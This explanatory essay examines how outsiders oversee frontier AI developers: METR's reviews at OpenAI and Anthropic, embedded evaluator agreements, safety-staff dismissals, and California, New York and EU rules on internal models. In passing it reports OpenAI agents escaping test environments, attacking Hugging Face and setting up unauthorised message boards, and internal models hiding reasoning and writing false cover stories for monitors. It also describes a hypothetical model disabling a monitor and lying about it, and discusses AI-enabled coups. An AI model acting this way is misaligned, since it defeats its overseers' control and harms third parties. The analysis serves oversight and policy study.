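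The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the internal prototype that did most of the damage, which OpenAI said was closed to its own researchers too, and they had to request data rather than retrieve it themselves. Many transcripts were too long for anyone to read in the time available, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI switched off the filters blocking this work, and by the third visit it had raised the speed limit tenfold. The investigators' main tool came from the company they were investigating, and 122 of the transcripts were records of that same model's runs. METR warns that its AI analysts made mistakes that its staff didn't notice for some time, and that there are probably more.

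OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but it had agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The private version quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, and METR marked the passages it had to paraphrase. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some edits in response, but readers can't see where the wording was softened.

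A LessWrong forum commenter responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody in any other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it, stop the free credits or not invite the investigators next time. METR concedes that it knew a developer might be less willing to call in outsiders after a serious incident if this report went badly, and that this affected some of its judgment calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims.

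The report was independent in some ways, contrary to the commenter's claim. METR took no money, demanded better data and got it, and described hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another company. But this kind of pressure would be more likely to affect the wording than the facts, and readers are least able to check the wording. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive tells more to a board that is less likely to interfere. A developer has an even easier option, which is to choose its evaluators and decide whether to invite them back.

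### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large assessment lasted much longer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

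On 15 October, during this work, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It said it could not veto their reports, though it could require narrow redactions.

METR wanted to know how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters to overseers because if AI helps build better AI, a company can reach a dangerous ability sooner than its past pace would suggest, and a board that meets every few months has less time to react.

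METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured this mainly with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and it wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

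The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR checked it by including models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An outsider would want to see the underlying data before choosing between these explanations.

Most of that data is missing from the published report. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

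That reason is serious, because competitors would like to copy the details of how a company speeds up its research, and people who worry about a race to build powerful AI shouldn't want them to. The same cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the material it would have withheld on safety grounds alone.

Anthropic did not stop METR from sharing its main conclusions or from disclosing the cuts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that it had described every important redaction in some way, although a few were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR's readers therefore know that the evidence exists and which conclusions depend on it, unlike the board in the earlier approval example, which could not tell a hidden test result from a test that nobody had run. But readers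 have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. A second group of experts would be most useful here, but the redactions keep them from seeing the material.

### The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report

METR also reviewed Anthropic's public account of the same subject in its August 2026 Risk Report, and could compare it with the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was slightly below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor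 of 2 overall."

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that describing the speed-up as about two would have been more informative than describing it as below two.

The public wording matters because someone who reads "not yet" will probably assume the speed-up was well below two, and Anthropic's own staff did not think it was. Anthropic can fairly answer that the sentence matched its best estimate, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial when nobody can measure the speed-up to within even 20%. The sentence may well have been true, but the doubt about it appeared only in the private version, which makes this a mild form of selective briefing.

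In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Misjudging this could matter even if the current models are safe, because a company that thinks it is still below a threshold has less reason to prepare for what comes after it.

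Anthropic's directors were probably better informed than the public, because the company's policy entitles them to the report itself. If Anthropic followed the policy, they could read that the speed-up might exceed a factor of two. Governments, competitors and journalists got a more confidently worded sentence, and they know the versions differed only because METR had read both.

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, published in February. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for eleven weeks. So evaluators don't always lose access after a critical review, although one friendly response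 from one company is weak evidence of what would happen after a really damaging finding.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Ten days later OpenAI published the principles it wanted them to follow. One was that the company should have time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is normal for security flaws, because publishing them early helps attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that executives ignored a warning, because the company can't fix that with a software update.

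The agreements followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test whether training encourages models to undermine OpenAI's controls, whether models do so in tests or in everyday use inside the company, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within the access it has agreed. Transluce, a nonprofit, will assess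 the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

Goodfire will help OpenAI look inside its models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. The work could still make the models safer, but it is not oversight in the sense that METR's work is.

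| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six days, July and August 2026 | Eleven weeks, August to October 2026 | Four months, announced in November 2026 | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Seven questions about one week of events | How far AI speeds up research | Whether models undermine OpenAI's controls | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
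| Records and staff | About 1,300 transcripts; nine researchers | Test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use; about 15 interviews | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, old transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can keep out of print | Any non-public information | Any non-public information | Confidential information; some of what staff say | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models |

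All four agreements let the evaluators tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo adds that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will also publish a list of the further access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

The last row contains two important limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish anything about it. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also used only internally. If Transluce had been inside OpenAI in June under these terms and had found that the prototype was escaping its test environment, it could not have published that finding.

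The SSC might have, though. Transluce will send the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can take disputes over access or redactions directly to it. This gives the committee at least one account that no executive has edited, from people who have looked at the models themselves. For a committee that may not have heard about the agents' escapes until July, that is probably more useful than another right to request reports. The findings will still cover only the subjects in the agreement, and the first won't be ready until 2027.

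The other limit is that Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that weakens its conclusions. OpenAI has a reasonable case for this rule, because employees can be wrong and an evaluator that published a mistaken remark as fact would mislead readers. But the rule also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish the evidence OpenAI has most reason to fear.

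Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say these terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends, and can reject them over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, whereas OpenAI's pilots run for weeks or months. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but thinks the company seems to be retreating from a much stronger promise.

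The pilots may also be a first step. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow this one with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details. OpenAI has already allowed more than six days on another project. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. They published the result on 22 October. A METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results.

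### Three dismissals

In the weeks between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its six days at the company. Wang was a programme manager.

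OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Press reports said they had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation, which OpenAI did not name. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the material concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

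On 8 October the three published a four-page letter. The news site The Information had written about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and the three denied leaking concerns about this to the site. They also denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR. They wrote that dismissals "executed and communicated so abruptly" were chilling the company's open culture, and they feared that OpenAI might use their case to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access.

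*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Wang have described different grounds for their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of looking at an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

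OpenAI replied that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack, and it has not published the specific reasons for them.

These accounts can't all be complete, but nobody outside can tell which is wrong. Korbak could have passed METR something his role did not cover, such as details of OpenAI's servers that an attacker could use, or he could have answered a question METR was entitled to ask and annoyed somebody senior. The messages and any written instructions Korbak had about dealing with METR would largely settle the matter. Greg Casar, one of the congressmen who had already questioned OpenAI about its agents, said the company seemed to be firing whistleblowers and that he would demand transparency. The lawyer Charlie Bullock noted that California's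 whistleblower law generally does not protect people who take information to a private organisation, and withheld judgment on the dismissals.

The worst outcome feared in the letter has not happened, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks after the dismissals became public. It is less clear whether the case led to tighter access. The terms of the November pilots are narrower than Altman had promised, but OpenAI could have had ordinary security reasons for that, and no public evidence links the narrower terms to the three researchers.

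The case probably affects informal contact whichever side is right. An evaluator new to a large company doesn't know what to ask for. Staff tell it which database is incomplete, which chart is misleading and who remembers the first alert. In a small example from METR's August report, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, well before the dates that OpenAI had put in scope. OpenAI had already mentioned the May boards at a security conference, so the researchers revealed little that was secret. But their remark shows that July was not the first time, a point outside the seven questions. Under Apollo's terms, an evaluator who heard the same remark today would need to confirm it independently or get OpenAI's attestation before publishing it.

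An OpenAI employee who reads about Korbak learns that he lost the job of talking to METR, and that he says this was because of how he did it. The employee does not learn what Korbak did wrong, if anything. The cautious response is to answer only what METR asks and copy in a lawyer. Wang drew a similar lesson for her former colleagues, writing that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next. If many employees respond this way, evaluators may find out less even if they keep every formal right in their agreements. They would also find this hard to prove, because they can report a document that OpenAI refused to hand over but not a remark that an employee decided not to make.

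OpenAI does need rules about what its staff may tell evaluators. A description of its infrastructure would help an attacker, and evaluators are targets too. METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed that no sensitive information was lost. OpenAI could protect such secrets and still reassure its staff by publishing a list of what they may tell an embedded evaluator without asking first, and it could do so without discussing the three cases.

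## Models kept inside the company, and the laws that require reports on them

Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about the models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on what a company chooses to say about such models and on what the law requires it to report. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that cover some of these models.

### Why an unreleased model is the easiest to keep quiet about

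A company can't hide much about a model it sells. It publishes a system card, customers complain, researchers try to break the safeguards, and journalists and competitors compare the model with others. A director who never got a briefing on GPT-6 Astra could still have learned a good deal about it from the newspapers. None of this happens with a model that only the company's own staff use. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that information about such models becomes public only if the company discloses it.

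The internal version of a model can also be riskier than the public one. Developers often let their researchers use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let an internal model read the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

In 2025, Stix and colleagues expected competition to make companies reveal less about their best models, release fewer of them, and perhaps keep some in-house for as long as they are in use.

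In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had no plans to release "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Claude Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It said its staff used both models heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. It also admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect increases in ability. The public learned this because Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report. A developer without such a policy could have used the same model in the same way without telling the public.

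By November the gap between internal and public models had apparently grown. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones.

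An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers its own use of models. Anthropic added that it may hold back even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security.

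The article relies on unnamed sources and gives no test scores, so readers can't tell how far ahead the internal models are or how badly the tests went. But its main claim is plausible. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, and an unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If the companies start keeping their best models in-house, much of the reporting that outsiders rely on will no longer cover the most dangerous models, because a release triggers that reporting.

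Other dangerous industries don't wait for a sale. Kwon and Casper point out that the US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site, and that drug companies must send regulators their trial plans and results before and during testing. They find that AI laws handle internal use badly in several ways:

- The laws often leave it unclear whether internal use counts at all.
- They set fixed dates for reports, although staff can retrain an internal model every day or connect it to new tools.
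- Some let regulators demand detailed information, but a regulator can't ask about a model it has never heard of. Wells Fargo's directors had a similar problem with their right to see the bank's records.

Kwon and Casper accept that the line between testing a model and using it is hard to draw. A researcher who writes code with a new model, for example, is doing both. Anthropic also trains many versions it never means to release, so a separate government report on each could slow ordinary research and make the few reports that matter harder to notice.

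### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from its own use of its models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

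Every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can set another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. Journalists can't get the summaries through public-records requests, and within the office only staff with "a specific need to know" may see them. This secrecy is reasonable, because a summary could describe a weakness the company hasn't fixed yet. But the company writes the summary itself and doesn't have to attach the test data, and Kwon and Casper note that the law provides no independent way to check it. They also note that SB 53 requires companies to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but doesn't define the word.

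The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the office sooner, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

But the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if someone is injured or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

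It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack to California. The attack injured nobody, as far as anyone knows. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents broke out of a badly isolated test without deceiving the company in the sense the law requires. Outsiders can't use a records request to find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because incident reports are confidential too. From January 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents, but it will contain only anonymised totals.

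Companies may cut material from the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. A company can violate the law by missing a report, breaking its own framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Since a large developer earns more than $500 million a year, the penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

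### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same definitions as SB 53 and the same rules on redaction. It also requires companies to send quarterly summaries about internal use to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, unless the office agrees to a different schedule.

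A company will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Without the second condition, a company could postpone the deadline by delaying its conclusion. Anthropic's 30-day limit for reporting on a much riskier internal model has that weakness.

Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that identifies them and their main owners, and renew it every two years. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, according to Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The office will know from these statements which companies to watch, but Kwon and Casper point out that it won't know which internal models they have.

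The RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. A developer could try to avoid it by keeping a model and everyone who uses it in California, but SB 53 would still apply there.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They are harder to apply to an unreleased model, because a company's obligations begin when it places a model on the market.

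Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most internal models anyway. They rely on Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's binding articles. It treats a model as placed on the market when the company that built it uses it in an AI system and puts that system into service. The Act counts supplying a system for the company's own use as putting it into service, so a developer that gives its engineers a coding agent built on its own model would seem to have placed that model on the market. The recital exempts some purely internal uses, but states that models posing systemic risk, the Act's term for the most powerful ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Act also exempts systems built only for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper don't think this covers a tool for speeding up commercial development.

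The argument is plausible but untested, and it depends on the company using the system in the EU, which a US developer could avoid by keeping the model away from its European offices.

Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory must give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed Model Report, with test results, by the time it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that for a purely internal model, the office mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. It could read how a company tests for dangerous abilities without learning that a model had one. But under their own reading of Recital 97, the same model would count as on the market and need the full report. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a company has an incentive to choose the reading that requires less.

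The Code requires reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before its release. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. If the Code covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have had five days to report the attack after learning that its agents were involved.

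Companies may shorten the safety documents they publish, but the AI Office is entitled to the full versions, except for anything national security law prevents them from sharing. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $300 million.

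| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Regular reports on internal models | Summary of risk assessments every three months | Summary of risk assessments every three months | Description of procedures; a full report only if the model counts as on the market |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office of the European Commission |
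| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The federal government: a bill and a voluntary accord

An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the US government, but President Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, CGTN (2026) reports.

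Congress has not replaced that rule. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Kwon and Casper show that even if passed, it would do little about internal models. It would prohibit developers from deploying a model without complying, but it counts a model as deployed only once it leaves the developer's custody. A company could break the rules for years with a model it never released, and officials could not detect this without a whistleblower.

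The White House has relied on voluntary promises instead. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, the AI developer owned by SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first dates for the accord's commitments, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" have held a meeting of an independent board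 committee to review compliance.

The board meeting may be the most useful of these steps, since it would let independent directors ask questions without waiting for a launch. But it is the only step that the companies have merely promised to aim for. The accord is voluntary, and it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The published deadlines don't mention unreleased models, so an auditor could spend a year on products that customers already use. Trump also plans to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

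### Whom an employee can safely tell

Employees are the most likely source of information about a model that nobody outside the company has seen. SB 53 protects employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong.

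She can report the problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix it. The company can't punish her for reporting it or use a contract to stop her. If she sues over her dismissal and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

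This protection is strong, but it covers few people. An engineer in another role has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations, and a dangerous model may not break any law. SB 53 also does not list the Office of Emergency Services among the recipients of protected reports, even though companies send their own reports there. An employee worried about a danger that breaks no law would be safer going to the attorney general. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

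SB 53's list doesn't include journalists or private safety organisations either. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who commented on OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, thought disclosures to outside safety groups "probably shouldn't be" protected.

There is a good case for Bullock's view. An attorney general can investigate a company and must answer to voters. A private group may have poor security or ties to a competitor, and may have no duty to keep what it hears secret. If employees could lawfully give server plans to any organisation that called itself a safety group, a foreign intelligence service could set one up to obtain them.

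On the other hand, officials may not understand what they receive. METR's researchers could probably tell quickly whether a test result was alarming, but a lawyer in the attorney general's office would have to ask someone like them. Legislators could avoid most of the danger by protecting only disclosures to an evaluator or auditor that the company has let in. If the six companies keep their promise under the accord, each will have such an auditor by the new year.

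### Who must hear about one dangerous result

Suppose that on 7 December 2026, testers at a large Californian developer find that a new model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The company decides never to release the model, but 400 of its researchers keep using it. Nobody has been hurt, and the model hasn't deceived anyone. The company sent California its most recent quarterly summary on 30 November.

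| Possible recipient | Must the company tell them? |
|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes, in the summary due at the end of February 2027, if the company has assessed the risk from internal use |
| New York's new office | Not in 2026; after that, in a quarterly summary, if the company develops or uses the model partly in New York |
| The EU's AI Office | Probably not, unless staff in the EU use the model |
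| The US federal government | No |
| The auditor hired under the accord | No law requires it |
| METR or another evaluator | Only if its agreement covers the model |
| Customers and the public | No |
| The company's own board | No disclosure law requires it |

The short deadlines for incidents don't apply, because a test result is not an incident. The company could therefore lawfully wait almost 12 weeks before telling any government about the model, and the February summary might include only one sentence about it. The company couldn't publicly claim that none of its models had this ability, because SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it could stay silent, like the executives in the earlier board example.

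The directors can stop the 400 researchers from using the model, but SB 53 gives them less information about it than it gives a state office. The law requires a large developer to share employees' anonymous safety reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. Under the law, the developer would therefore have to tell the board about the result only if an employee was worried enough to report it.

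The company's own policy might do more than the reporting laws. Under Anthropic's policy, the board would receive a Risk Report on the model, but perhaps not until the next regular report. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have to ask for the result. Delaware law sets no deadline for telling directors about it.

Suppose that in late January the model switches off a monitoring tool during ordinary work and lies to its developer about it. If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, it is an incident, and the company must report it to California's office within 15 days. If the RAISE Act covers the model, the company must also report it to New York's office within 72 hours. Neither law requires the company to tell its board.

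The company already has to write the quarterly summary, so legislators could fix this with little extra work by requiring it to send its directors the same document on the same day, with the test scores attached. Stix and colleagues also propose a dedicated body inside the company to oversee decisions about internal use. If that body had to see the test results first, someone with the power to refuse would know about the biological weapon result before the 400 researchers started work.

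## Building the most advanced AI in secret: the arguments for and against

In the biological weapon example, 400 researchers could use a dangerous model for almost 12 weeks before anyone had to tell a government about it. People who worry about espionage would object that 400 is far too many. They want AI developers to work more like the Manhattan Project, where General Groves let people know only what their own task required. Their critics fear that such a project would give a handful of people enormous power, with nobody able to check how they used it.

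### What a spy could steal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *Lock Down the Labs*, its chapter on security, identifies two things worth stealing: a finished model's weights, and research ideas that let a developer get more out of the same chips. Aschenbrenner estimated that protecting the ideas could help American companies as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He complained that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, although probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough.

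His worst case was the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. The thief could catch up very quickly, and both countries would race ahead with no time for safety work. He thought the United States would have a reasonable margin to make its systems safe if it led by one or two years, but none if it led by only one or two months. Safety was therefore one of his main reasons for secrecy. He called for data centres cut off from the internet, strict vetting, rigid separation between teams, and a rule that more than one person must approve running any code. He doubted that companies could manage this without the government. He answered those who feared delays by arguing that American research at 90% of full speed was better than faster research that China instantly stole.

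Aschenbrenner used the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged his colleagues in 1939 and 1940 to stop publishing results on nuclear fission. Szilard later said that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by 18 months. The two positions are consistent, because he wanted to keep the results from Germany and not from the other people building the bomb.

A newer study from RAND, an American research organisation, is more cautious. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, stealing two years of ideas would help a spy as much as an eightfold increase in computing power. The study lists 44 ways for ideas to get out. Many don't involve hacking; an employee can give away an idea in a casual conversation,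 for example. For this reason, the study's central principle is compartmentalization.

At the two highest of the study's five security levels, researchers might have to work in isolated, shielded rooms and accept limits on travel and communication. The study leaves it to others to judge whether this is worthwhile. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the LessWrong forum, warns that security strong enough to keep out a state would slow safety research considerably, along with everything else.

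AI companies have already taken some steps in this direction. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI sped up this work after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a competing model, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The Decoder writes that under a practice called "information tenting", employees could work only on projects they had specific clearance for. Only approved staff could discuss one model, o1, and only in designated areas, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI locks down operations after DeepSeek model concerns*.

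Such rules needn't apply to directors, but they do reduce the number of employees who might notice a problem in a colleague's project and mention it to a director.

### The exclusive-access argument

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. One of the three dangers they describe is exclusive access to the strongest AI. The argument has five steps:

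1. Future AI systems will outperform the best human experts at skills that help someone seize power, such as hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy.
2. Few projects will be able to build these systems, and perhaps only one. Costs are rising, a project whose AI does its own research could pull away from the rest, and a government might merge projects for the sake of security.
3. The leading projects will keep their strongest systems to themselves, at least for some months.
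4. Inside each project, access will narrow to a few leaders. Security rules will shut out most employees, and AI will replace researchers who now need access to do their jobs. A chief executive or a president could demand to be exempt from the rules.
5. These leaders could hide what their systems can do, so outsiders wouldn't know that there was anything to check.

If all five hold, a few people could become far more capable than the institutions that normally restrain them. The delay in the third step matters more as research speeds up. At today's pace, a project that stays silent for six months hides six months of progress. If AI made research ten times faster, the same silence would hide progress that now takes five years.

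This process can start without anyone plotting anything. Each restriction can be sensible, and Aschenbrenner's essay gives good reasons for several of them. Forethought thinks many potential usurpers would act only if they found themselves in a position to succeed. Safeguards that keep anyone from drifting into that position could therefore prevent many attempts to seize power.

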